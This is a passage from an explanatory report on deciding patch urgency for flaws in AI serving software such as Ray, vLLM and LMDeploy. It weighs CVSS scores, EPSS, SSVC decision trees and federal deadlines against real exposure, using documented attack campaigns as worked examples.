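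Oligo Security, which named the flaw, makes the opposing argument in *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised*. Oligo reports that many ready-made templates for installing Ray in the cloud opened the dashboard on every network interface and forwarded its port, which could put it on the internet by default. Industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of the job interface or the CVE. In Oligo's view, people who build AI systems are rarely security specialists, and a warning in the documentation doesn't protect those who never read it.

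The CVSS score depends on which side is right, so it can't settle this dispute. FIRST tells assessors to count only what an attacker gains from an attack. If everyone who can reach the cluster is already entitled to run programs on it, as Anyscale assumes, then submitting a job gains them nothing, all three impacts are None and the score is 0. If strangers can reach the cluster, they gain complete control and the score is 9.8. No deployment between these two would justify a middle score such as 5.

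Anyscale's security model works for a cluster whose network admits only trusted people. But even on a private network, it gives full control of the cluster to every colleague and to any intruder who has taken over a colleague's computer. Anyscale also had evidence from 2024 onwards that many users were not meeting its conditions.

### What attackers did with exposed clusters

Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters and refers to "thousands" of servers because each cluster is made up of many machines. Most clusters already had cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave an attacker remote control. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 participants in a shared mining pool. Attackers had also copied password files, and the machines contained database passwords, private SSH keys for logging in to other servers, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe.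 Many clusters ran with full administrator rights. When TechTarget covered Oligo's findings, Anyscale said it had received no reports of exploitation.

Oligo estimates that the machines and computing power involved could be worth almost a billion dollars. At the top price it quotes, $858,480 a year for one machine, that would rent about 1,165 machines for a year, so the figure is the value of what attackers could have used, not a measured loss. Oligo also dates the attacks to September 2023, because an address linked to one miner had been accepting connections since then. There is firmer evidence for 21 February 2024, when the first miner Oligo found was installed on a cluster. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack campaigns, repeats the September date but cites Oligo for it.

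Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), also of Oligo, describe a second campaign in November 2025, in which attackers used the same interface to build a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that spread itself to more clusters. The attackers updated their tools through the code-hosting service GitLab. GCVE's entry has listed the flaw as exploited since 20 November 2025, based on a public report.

### A Critical score that owners did not see

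The CVE Program marks a record as "disputed" when someone contests it, without deciding who is right. Oligo says that many scanners ignore disputed records, and the flaw was also missing from OSV's database when Oligo checked. A scan could therefore have missed the flaw on an exposed cluster even while an attacker was mining cryptocurrency there. GCVE's entry shows that CISA has not added the flaw to its KEV catalog. CISA's reason is unknown, but it requires a clear remedy before it lists a flaw, and the maker offered no patch for this one.

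The 9.8 was accurate for exposed clusters, since attackers needed no account and took complete control. Even owners who saw the score had no fixed version to install. They had to put the cluster behind a firewall or add a login in front of it, and a team that tracks progress by counting patches has no obvious place to record either step.

Ray version 2.52.0 added a login token but left it off unless the operator sets RAY_AUTH_MODE to "token". VulnCheck, which is also a CNA, treated this as a new flaw. Its *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* scores the flaw 9.3 and notes that Anyscale planned to turn the token on by default later. The CVE Program then rejected the new record after a dispute. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-34351*, it was rejected because it did not describe a valid vulnerability under Anyscale's own security model and because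 it overlapped with the 2023 record, which has a score of 9.8.

### A web page that could reach a private Ray server

Many developers run Ray on their own computers to test programs before sending them to a cluster. A server used this way may listen only on 127.0.0.1, so other machines cannot connect to it, but the developer's browser can. Versions of Ray before 2.52.0 did too little to check where a browser's request came from. A malicious page could run code on the developer's machine by using DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat a local server as part of a website. MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025), the official record for this flaw (CVE-2025-62593), classes it partly as cross-site request forgery, in which a page makes a visitor's browser send requests the visitor never intended.

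GitHub published the record on 26 November 2025 with a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.4, which is Critical. The vector in OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) has the most severe value for every base metric except User Interaction, which is Passive because the developer only has to open a page. Three of the values represent serious damage to other systems, and without them the flaw would score 8.7, which is High.

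Network is the better choice for the attack vector, even though the Ray server refuses connections from other machines. Ray received the malicious request through its own network port, and the person who wrote the web page could be anywhere. FIRST's rule gives Local when a browser saves a malicious document that another program then opens, but Ray was not opening a saved file.

An attacker could therefore reach a developer's computer without a direct network route if the developer had Ray running and opened a malicious page in Firefox or Safari. A malicious advertisement on an ordinary website would be enough. A firewall that blocks incoming connections would not help, because the browser makes the connection from inside the firewall. An owner who checked the bind address and changed the attack vector to Local would have lowered the severity score because of a barrier that the attack bypasses.

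Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) shows that NVD had marked the record "Deferred", so GitHub's score stood without a second assessment from NVD, although Red Hat rated the flaw "Important". On 17 August 2026, 264 days after publication, CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

EPSS gave almost no warning. An entry from Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, dated the day after CISA's listing, shows a 0.37 per cent probability of attack in the next month. That put the flaw at the 30th percentile, below about 70 per cent of all scored flaws. The low score fits the known gap in the EPSS data, since a sensor at the edge of a network can't detect traffic between a browser and a program on the same computer. The entry gives the report of successful exploitation a confidence of 70 per cent and doesn't show how many developers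 were attacked.

The base score was more useful to owners for this flaw than for the other three main flaws here. A team that upgraded everything rated Critical within a month would have fixed it by the end of 2025. A team that waited for a high EPSS probability, or dismissed the alert because the server was private, would have left the flaw open until CISA listed it.

### LMDeploy and the systems behind it

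LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory, can answer questions about images. If a user supplies a link instead of a file, the server downloads the image. Before the fix for CVE-2026-33626, the download function followed any link, including one to a private address. This flaw is a server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider gets the server to send requests on their behalf.

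The Hacker News (2026) reports a score of 7.5 (High) for the LMDeploy flaw. CVSS version 3.1 gives that score to an easy remote attack that causes a total loss of confidentiality and no other harm. This matches the maintainers' description of access to cloud metadata, internal networks and sensitive resources. An assessor could also have argued for Scope Changed, since the private systems behind LMDeploy often belong to separate security zones. That would raise the score to 8.6, which is still High.

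Anyone who could submit an image link could reach the flaw, including customers of a website that passes images to a private LMDeploy server. The flaw also exposed other systems. For example, if LMDeploy runs on the same machine as a database that accepts only local connections, an outsider can send requests to the database through LMDeploy. The database's owner would have no alert or score to consult, because the database software itself is not vulnerable.

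The first-hand account comes from Sysdig, a security company that ran a decoy LMDeploy server. Sysdig recorded the first attempt 12 hours and 31 minutes after GitHub published the advisory on 21 April 2026. *LMDeploy CVE-2026-33626* (Chizhik, 2026) puts the attempt at 03:35 UTC on 22 April, so the advisory must have appeared at about 15:04 UTC the day before. In Europe, the interval ran from the afternoon to the next morning.

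In one session of about eight minutes, the visitor used the image loader to try to reach Amazon's instance metadata service, a Redis data store and the port of a MySQL database. The metadata service gives a cloud machine information about itself, often including temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. Someone who obtained those credentials could read stored files or start new machines, depending on what the account allows, and the 7.5 score does not include that later damage.

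Sysdig's report is evidence of how fast attackers read advisories, but it doesn't show that anyone lost data. The target was a decoy, and one session may be the work of one person. Expel's count of AI-related flaws in the KEV catalog, which ran to 19 August 2026, did not include this flaw. Still, the owner of a real server would have had at most half a day to react. Sysdig notes that GitHub's advisory received its CVE identifier only later, so an owner whose scanner relies on CVE records might have had no alert when the first attempt came.

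### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out the two Mooncake flaws, which repeat the PyNcclPipe pattern.

| Flaw | Published score | What an attacker needed, besides a vulnerable version | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyNcclPipe (vLLM) | 9.8, or 7.5 from Red Hat | An optional feature in use and a route to its port | None known |
| ShadowRay (Ray) | 9.8, disputed | A route to the dashboard's port | Hundreds of clusters, and a second campaign in 2025 |
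| Browser flaw (Ray) | 9.4 | A developer who opened a malicious page while Ray was running | Listed by CISA after 264 days |
| Image loader (LMDeploy) | 7.5 | A way to submit an image link | One session on a decoy after 12.5 hours |

A team that worked through these flaws from the highest published score to the lowest would have started with PyNcclPipe, which no one is known to have attacked, and finished with LMDeploy. If the team's scanner hid disputed records, ShadowRay would not have been on the list.

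PyNcclPipe and ShadowRay have the same vector, and both makers told users to keep the vulnerable port on a trusted network. Much of the difference in what happened probably comes from how many installations had the port open, which none of the eight CVSS metrics measures. Ray's job interface is central to the product and installation templates often exposed it, whereas PyNcclPipe was an experimental feature that operators had to switch on.

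Red Hat gave a score of 7.5 to a flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole server but is hard to reach. LMDeploy's flaw also scored 7.5, though it is easy to reach and only reveals information. An owner who read the CVSS vectors could tell the two apart and might treat them very differently, but a list that shows only the scores would rank them as equal.

Network position was also an unreliable guide to exposure. It mattered most for ShadowRay, where a firewall in front of the dashboard would have kept strangers out. A firewall would have done little for the Ray developer with a malicious page open, or for a private LMDeploy server that receives links from a public website. Those two attacks depended on whether an attacker's input could reach the software, which neither a base score nor a list of open ports would have shown.

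### How common such gaps are

The cases in this section were chosen because rating and exposure differed, so they can't show how often the two agree. These flaws are well documented because something about them was unusual. When attackers exploit a flaw rated 9.8 on public servers and owners then patch it, the flaw rarely gets a long report about what its score means. The LiteLLM flaw came close to that pattern.

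Oligo and Sysdig, which both sell security products, narrow the selection further by publishing the attacks that their own methods can detect. Oligo could study ShadowRay because the clusters were open to anyone, including researchers, and Sysdig could time the LMDeploy attack because it had a decoy running. Attacks on private vLLM clusters would leave few such traces. The cases cover only three products, and the three vLLM flaws come from one design choice, so those flaws are closer to one example than three.

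A single case can still refute a general claim. The Ray browser flaw shows that outsiders can sometimes attack a server listening on 127.0.0.1, and the PyNcclPipe flaw shows that a server can run a vulnerable version of the software without being exploitable.

To estimate how common these gaps are, researchers would need to take a random sample of CVE records for AI tools and note whether each flaw depends on an optional feature, a particular network layout or input from a third party. If 20 of 100 sampled flaws depended on an optional feature, the true share would probably be between 13 and 29 per cent. To estimate exposure, researchers would also need to know how many owners had turned each feature on, and for most private installations only the owners know this.

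## How to combine severity with exposure when deciding urgency

To decide when to patch a flaw, a server's owner has to combine its CVSS score with the evidence of attacks and who can reach the server. One method adjusts the CVSS score to reflect the deployment. Another multiplies severity by the probability of an attack, and a third uses a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a number.

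A fully adjusted score, which FIRST calls CVSS-BTE, stays on the familiar scale, so an organisation that sets deadlines by severity label can keep those deadlines. But a firewall changes the score only slightly, so a team could adjust hundreds of scores and still find its public and private gateways next to each other on the list.

### Why severity times probability is not risk

Risk analysts often calculate expected loss by multiplying the probability of an event by its cost. If a LiteLLM gateway has a 2 per cent chance of a break-in this month and the theft of its keys would cost the owner $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000. For a test gateway with the same chance of a break-in but only $100 at stake, the expected loss is $2.

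Multiplying a CVSS base score by an EPSS probability isn't the same calculation, because neither number measures what the formula requires. EPSS estimates the chance that sensors somewhere in the world will record an attempt, not the chance that an attack on this gateway will succeed. The base score leaves out what the server holds, so it doesn't measure the harm a successful attack would do. It also includes how easy the flaw is to exploit, so the product counts likelihood twice. The result would be the same for both gateways.

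Multiplying a CVSS score by an EPSS probability can also rank flaws in an arbitrary order. Suppose one flaw scores 9.8 with an EPSS probability of 10 per cent, and another scores 7.5 with 12 per cent. The products are 0.98 and 0.90, so the first flaw ranks higher. But CVSS scores support only a ranking by severity, and that ranking would stay the same on a scale that gave the second flaw 8.5. Its product would then be 1.02, and it would rank higher instead.

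For the Ray browser flaw, which has a severity score of 9.4, the product of severity and EPSS probability rose about 46-fold in three weeks. On the day after CISA's listing, the probability was 0.37 per cent and the product was 0.03. By 9 September, the probability was 16.9 per cent, according to CIRCL, and the product was 1.6.

EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, but not whether they already have. In a paper that NIST published in May 2025, Mell and Spring proposed the Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV) metric, which combines a flaw's past EPSS probabilities to estimate the chance that someone has already exploited it. A flaw with an EPSS probability of 5 per cent in each of twelve successive 30-day periods has a LEV of 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46 per cent.

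LEV can help identify flaws that may be missing from the KEV catalog, but it misses exploitation that the sensors behind EPSS don't detect. If the Ray browser flaw's EPSS score had stayed at 0.37 per cent from publication until CISA listed it, its LEV would have been about 3 per cent. A flaw's LEV is also the same for every deployment.

### SSVC's tree for the people who run the software

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses decision trees instead of arithmetic. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* describes it as a way to rate a flaw by the risk to a particular stakeholder, and warns that no single version suits everyone. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives an example tree for deployers, the organisations that run the software. Each decision covers one patch on one installed copy, so a company would decide separately about a public gateway and a test server with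 the same flaw.

The owner first rates exploitation as Active if there is reliable public evidence of real attacks, Public PoC if a proof of concept is publicly available or the way to exploit the flaw is well known, and None otherwise. Ray's missing login would count as Public PoC even without published code, since an attacker only has to submit a job.

System exposure is Small for a local program or a highly controlled network. It is Controlled for a networked service with restrictions that reliably interrupt an attack, or for a flaw that attackers could exploit by first exploiting a few others. It is Open for a system on the internet or another widely accessible network where the owner can't plausibly restrict access. The internal network of a very large company might count as Open.

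The third branch, Automatable, is Yes if attackers can reliably automate the first four steps of an attack: finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and making it work.

Human impact combines harm to people with harm to the organisation's work. If the harm to people is negligible, the impact is Low if essential functions continue in some form, Medium if one of them fails, and Very High if the organisation can no longer carry out its mission. Greater harm to people raises the level. CERT/CC treats financial harm as part of safety, so an owner can count the bills a thief might run up with stolen keys.

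The answers lead to one of four outcomes. Defer means doing nothing for now, and Scheduled means patching at the next regular maintenance. Out-of-cycle means patching at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary. Immediate means putting all resources into the fix, even if normal operations have to pause.

The tree has 72 combinations of answers. These are the 24 for a flaw under active attack.

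| System exposure | Automatable | Low impact | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Small | Yes | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Controlled | No | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Controlled | Yes | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle |
| Open | No | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
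| Open | Yes | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate | Immediate |

Immediate appears nowhere else in the tree. A flaw with a public proof of concept is Scheduled in 18 of its 24 combinations, Out-of-cycle in four and Defer in two. With no known exploit, 18 combinations are again Scheduled and five are Defer. The remaining combination, an open system with an automatable attack and very high impact, is Out-of-cycle.

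For the LiteLLM flaw, where attacks are active and automated and the owner rates the impact High, a firewall that changes the gateway's exposure from Open to Controlled also changes the outcome from Immediate to Out-of-cycle. This is more useful to staff than the drop in the adjusted CVSS score from 9.3 to 8.7, because it means they can patch at the next opportunity instead of dropping other work.

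The tree's weakness is that it can recommend too slow a response before anyone reports an attack. On the day of the LMDeploy advisory, an owner of a public server who found no exploit would have got Scheduled, even with an automatable attack and High impact. The first recorded attempt came within 13 hours. The owner could reasonably have chosen Public PoC from the start, since server-side request forgery is an old technique, which would have given Out-of-cycle instead.

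### CISA's version has no exposure question

CISA publishes a different tree under the same name. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* lists the tree's outcomes as Track, Track*, Attend and Act. The inputs are exploitation, technical impact, automatability, mission prevalence (how much organisations' essential work depends on the product) and the effect on public well-being. Act, the most urgent outcome, calls for attention from an organisation's leaders and a fix as soon as possible.

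CISA's SSVC decision tree doesn't include system exposure as an input. That makes sense for an agency that advises thousands of organisations, and according to its guide, CISA uses the four decisions to communicate patching priorities. But an owner who adopts CISA's decision unchanged hasn't considered whether anyone can reach the server. Koscinski and colleagues' test of SSVC varied mission and well-being, so it doesn't show how well an exposure question works.

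### The federal deadlines

CISA's June 2026 directive, BOD 26-04, now governs patch deadlines for civilian federal agencies and takes exposure into account. CISA says it harmonises and improves two older directives, one on internet-accessible systems and one on the KEV catalog. The older directive on internet-accessible systems set deadlines by severity label, allowing 15 days for a Critical flaw and 30 for a High one.

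The new deadlines depend on four yes-or-no facts, and CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* lists the result for all 16 combinations. In the table below, "triage" means a forensic check for signs that an attacker has already got in.

| Publicly exposed | In KEV | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
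|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and triage |
| Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days and triage | 3 days | 3 days and triage |

The LiteLLM flaw is automatable and gives an attacker total control. Before CISA listed the flaw, these rules would have given a public gateway three days and a private one 60 days. After the listing, both would have had three days and needed a triage, so moving the gateway behind a firewall would no longer have extended the deadline.

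Every flaw outside the catalog gets a longer deadline when its system is taken off the public internet. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, calculates that this can move 76.7 per cent of a system's flaws to longer deadlines. The table implies a higher figure, because the catalog holds only a small share of all flaws. Tenable may have counted only the flaws that can then wait for the next major upgrade.

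The directive is meant to concentrate work on a few flaws. At one large agency that CISA analysed, 1 per cent of flaws had a three-day deadline and 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Even that 1 per cent may be hard to patch in time. CISA officials cited a Verizon report in which organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of KEV flaws in 2025, taking a median of 43 days. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

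Agencies may also lack some of the four facts. CISA says it publishes three of them for every CVE, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, counted such assessments for only 45.8 per cent. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data to fill the gap. Many of the CVEs without assessments may be old, since CISA's assessment programme started in 2024, but agencies still need deadlines for fixing old flaws on forgotten servers.

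### The three-day deadline for Ray

CISA required agencies to patch the Ray browser flaw or stop using Ray by 20 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. The catalog entry, which CIRCL reproduces, cites BOD 26-04, requires forensic triage and leaves each agency to assess its own systems' exposure to the internet.

The deadline for a developer's laptop depends on whether attackers can automate the attack, which CISA recorded inconsistently. Two copies of its assessment, both dated 17 August, list the technical impact as total, but one has Yes for automation and the other has No. For a laptop that accepts only local connections, and so is not publicly exposed, Yes means a deadline of three days with triage and No means 14 days. No seems to fit SSVC's definition better, because the attack needs a developer to open a page, but the updated CVE record has Yes.

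CISA cites an analysis of the RondoDox botnet as its reference for the attacks. The entry doesn't show whether the attacks went through developers' browsers or directly to open Ray ports, which would matter a good deal to the laptop's owner.

NVD analysed the flaw after all and scored it 8.8, which is High, against GitHub's 9.4. The disagreement didn't affect the federal deadline, because none of the four facts that determine it is a score. CISA has continued to set deadlines only days away. In late October it gave agencies until that Thursday to patch critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026).

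### Reachable without being accessible

In CERT/CC's guide to the directive, a system is publicly exposed if untrusted people can access it over a public network. Someone who checks only for public addresses would answer No for the private vLLM server behind the chat site, even though any customer could send the server a video link. If attackers could automate the attack through those links and the flaw were not in the catalog, that answer would give the server a 60-day deadline instead of a three-day one.

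FedRAMP, the federal cloud approval programme, has a better rule for this case. Its *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) separates internet-reachable flaws from internet-accessible systems. A flaw is reachable if data from the internet can trigger it, even when the vulnerable system has no route to the internet. FedRAMP's example is SQL injection into a database on a private network, where an application passes the attacker's text to the database. A filter that stops the harmful data before it reaches the vulnerable system makes the flaw unreachable.

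FedRAMP also tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless the providers have evidence that this isn't possible. Providers must judge whether each flaw is a "likely exploitable vulnerability" (LEV) in their own service, a judgement unrelated to NIST's LEV metric. In a notice of 16 June, FedRAMP (2026) made these rules mandatory by 7 December 2026, with a grace period until March 2027.

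### A procedure in five questions

The procedure below combines these methods and draws on the cases in vLLM, Ray and LMDeploy. No standards body has published it in this form, and nobody has tested it against records of attacks.

| Question | Check that answers it |
|---|---|
| 1. Are the affected version and feature present? | Package list of every Python environment and container; the advisory's conditions, compared with the settings the program is running with |
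| 2. Can an attacker reach the flaw by network or input? | List of listening ports; a connection test from another network; a trace of where prompts, links and files come from |
| 3. Is anyone exploiting it? | KEV catalog, CISA's notes in the CVE record, the maker's advisory, security companies' reports, the owner's logs |
| 4. What does the process hold or control? | The account it runs under, its stored keys, the folders it can open, its cloud permissions |
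| 5. What can the owner close today? | The test from question 2, repeated after the change |

The first question is whether the vulnerable software is present, because if it isn't, the flaw needs no further assessment. This can be hard to establish for AI tools. Field Effect, a security company, notes that people often install Ray as a Python package inside a machine-learning environment, where an inventory of ordinary applications may miss it. The command "pip show ray" gives the version in only one environment, so the owner has to run it in each environment and container. For products that include someone else's component, the product maker's statement may establish whether the flaw affects them. Red Hat's statement on the Ray browser flaw, in CIRCL's copy, lists 628 product entries as not affected, 51 as fixed and one as affected.

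For question 2, the connection test should find most routes through Docker, a proxy or a tunnel that the list of ports misses. Checking input takes more thought, because the owner has to trace every prompt, link, file and web page that a stranger can supply and see whether it reaches the affected code.

A KEV listing is enough to answer question 3, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that a vulnerability isn't being exploited, particularly for attacks through files and browsers. Similarly, a high EPSS probability is a reason to act quickly, but a low one does little to justify waiting.

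SSVC's human impact levels are a reasonable scale for question 4 if the owner counts both the loss of the server and what a thief could do with the keys. For example, a small program that holds an administrator's cloud key can matter more than a large one with no keys.

The fix for question 5 may be installing the patch, closing a port, or switching off a feature. If attackers are already using the flaw, responders should save evidence before patching, because restarting a server erases its memory. Under the federal guidance that Inside Privacy summarises, agencies preserve data in memory and then install critical patches, both within 24 hours of a KEV listing.

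The answers determine the deadline for patching. If the flaw is present, reachable and under attack, the owner should block the route to it the same day and patch it within three days, CISA's limit for its most urgent cases. If the flaw is present and reachable but there are no known attacks, the owner should patch it within a few days if the process holds something valuable, and otherwise can wait for the next maintenance. If nobody can reach the flaw, the patch can wait for routine maintenance, but the owner should set a date to test again. An owner who can't answer a question should assume the worse answer, as FedRAMP does for automation.

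### Four deployments

Four invented deployments, all in one company, show how the order changes.

**vLLM without the affected feature.** Staff use a private server that runs vLLM 0.8.3 on one machine. The scanner reports the PyNcclPipe flaw, rated 9.8. The program's settings show that PyNcclPipe is off, so the inquiry ends at question 1 and the upgrade can wait for routine maintenance. This conclusion no longer holds if someone adds a second machine and turns on cache sharing. It also applies only to the PyNcclPipe flaw, and a release that old will have others.

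Several research teams share a Ray cluster that any of 2,000 employees can connect to over the internal network. It runs a version from before 2.52.0, so the job interface has no login. The flaw is rated 9.8 but disputed. An intruder on any employee's computer could take over the cluster, which holds every team's cloud credentials. Attackers have taken over hundreds of publicly accessible clusters this way. The owner can limit the port today to the few machines that submit jobs. Within three days, the team upgrades and turns on the login token, which the upgrade leaves off.

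Suppose a company runs a public LMDeploy server that answers website visitors' questions about images, which they can upload or link to. The server has a flaw, rated 7.5, that lets a visitor make it connect to internal addresses by sending a link. An attacker has already tried this on a decoy. The company's server can obtain credentials for the cloud account that runs its main service. Today the owner can accept only uploaded files or block the server's connections to internal addresses, and then upgrade. The logs may show whether someone has already sent a link to a private address.

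A developer runs Ray 2.51 on a laptop at 127.0.0.1 and browses the web in Firefox. This version of Ray has a flaw, rated 9.4, that a malicious page could reach through the browser. CISA has confirmed attacks, and the laptop holds the developer's cloud keys. Stopping Ray blocks the attack in seconds, and upgrading takes a few minutes.

The table compares the procedure with the score and the two trees. The SSVC column uses an assumed impact of Medium for the cluster and the laptop and High for the LMDeploy server. The directive doesn't bind private companies, so its column is only for comparison.

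| Deployment | Published score | Federal deadline | SSVC deployer tree | Order under the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public LMDeploy server | 7.5 | 14 days | Immediate | 1 |
| Ray on a laptop | 9.4 | 3 or 14 days | Scheduled or Out-of-cycle | 2 |
| Shared Ray cluster | 9.8, disputed | 60 days | Out-of-cycle | 3 |
| vLLM without the feature | 9.8 | 60 days, from the alert alone | Not affected | 4 |

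The procedure puts LMDeploy first and vLLM last, whereas sorting by score would tie vLLM and the Ray cluster for first and put LMDeploy last. The Ray laptop goes ahead of the Ray cluster because a stranger can reach it without breaking in anywhere first and because its fix is quick. The cluster holds more, though, so the two could reasonably swap places. Their order hardly matters because both temporary fixes are available the same day.

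The federal deadlines also differ from the procedure. LMDeploy gets 14 days because the flaw itself discloses only some information, which counts as partial impact, and the directive doesn't cover what the stolen credentials would give access to. The cluster gets 60 days, despite two well-documented attack campaigns, because CISA hasn't listed the flaw. If the vLLM server had been public, an agency relying on the scanner's alert would have had three days to fix a flaw that nobody could exploit there.

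The laptop's SSVC outcome depends on how its owner reads the definitions. If exposure is Small and automation is No, the outcome is Scheduled. It becomes Out-of-cycle if the owner changes exposure to Open, because any website could deliver the attack, or changes automation to Yes.

### Exposure records go stale

Exposure can change in a minute, while a severity score changes only when someone revises it. CERT/CC warns that a firewall rule lowers exposure only until someone changes the rule, and it counts the reduction only where the organisation controls such changes. The directive requires agencies to identify and tag exposed systems continuously and to update their lists of public addresses every quarter. A quarterly list would miss an Ollama server that a developer exposes to the internet for an afternoon.

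This objection limits what an exposure check can justify. A closed port is a good reason to patch next month instead of tonight, but not to skip the patch, since the flaw becomes reachable again as soon as someone opens the port. The record should therefore include the dates of the test and the next one, and a change to the firewall, proxy or start-up settings should trigger a new test.

CERT/CC points out that a patched flaw can also return when someone rolls back the software or newly installs an old version. This is an easy mistake to make with AI tools, since a team may keep an old container because its models work with it.

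### Attackers who are already inside

Many intruders enter through a weak point at the edge of a network and move inwards. An employee who opens a malicious attachment can give an attacker access to the same network as the Ray cluster. A procedure that postpones fixing every internal flaw would leave that attacker many flaws to exploit.

Securin, a security vendor, argues that the federal table has this defect because it rates one flaw at a time. In its example, an attacker combines a flaw in a public web server with one in a Windows login system inside the network. Securin says each flaw would "defer alone", but together they let the attacker take over the organisation's central accounts. The table is a little stricter than Securin suggests, since a flaw on an exposed system always has a deadline of 60 days or less. The general point is still right, and 60 days is a long time to leave a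 flaw unfixed when it is half of a working attack.

SSVC partly accounts for attacks that combine flaws. It rates a system's exposure as Controlled, not Small, if attackers could reach the system through a short chain of other flaws. The owner has to judge when a chain is too long to be plausible, and AI models that write exploits may make longer chains practical. FedRAMP lists interaction with other known flaws among the factors providers should consider.

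Question 4 in the procedure has to account for most of this. A private system that holds the keys to many others should get a patch within days, even if no outsider can reach it directly. The Ray cluster is on the urgent list for that reason. An owner with a flat network, where every computer can connect to every other, should treat any internal service as reachable by anyone who gets into the network.

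### Judgement is harder to audit

An auditor can check in seconds whether a company patched every flaw rated 9.0 or more within 15 days, but needs much longer to check whether "no attacker can reach this" was true on a day last March. CERT/CC lets each team set its own outcomes based on how much risk it accepts, so one team may schedule a flaw that another patches out of cycle, and neither has made a mistake. A manager under pressure could also choose the answers that produce the least work.

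A CVSS score is less objective than it looks, since assessors in the study by Wunder and colleagues often changed their own ratings. But a published score comes from outside the company, which makes it harder for the company to skew. Decision trees can be inconsistent too, since CISA answered both yes and no on the same day to whether the Ray attack could be automated. Here, those two answers lead to deadlines eleven days apart.

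Written evidence helps more than a better formula would. The company can keep the vLLM server's start-up settings with the line of the advisory that limits the flaw to PyNcclPipe, and for the Ray cluster, a record of the failed connection test from an ordinary employee's computer. An auditor can repeat both checks. FedRAMP similarly requires cloud providers to report when they evaluated each flaw and whether it was reachable from the internet. Providers that recklessly dismiss flaws as unlikely to be exploitable risk their certification.

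An organisation with few staff may still prefer a fixed rule for most flaws, such as patching everything rated Critical within a month. It could then ask the five questions only about flaws that CISA has listed and flaws of any score in software that strangers can send data to. The fixed rule would not have covered the flaw in the public LMDeploy server, which scored 7.5, so a quick patch there would have depended on someone asking the questions.
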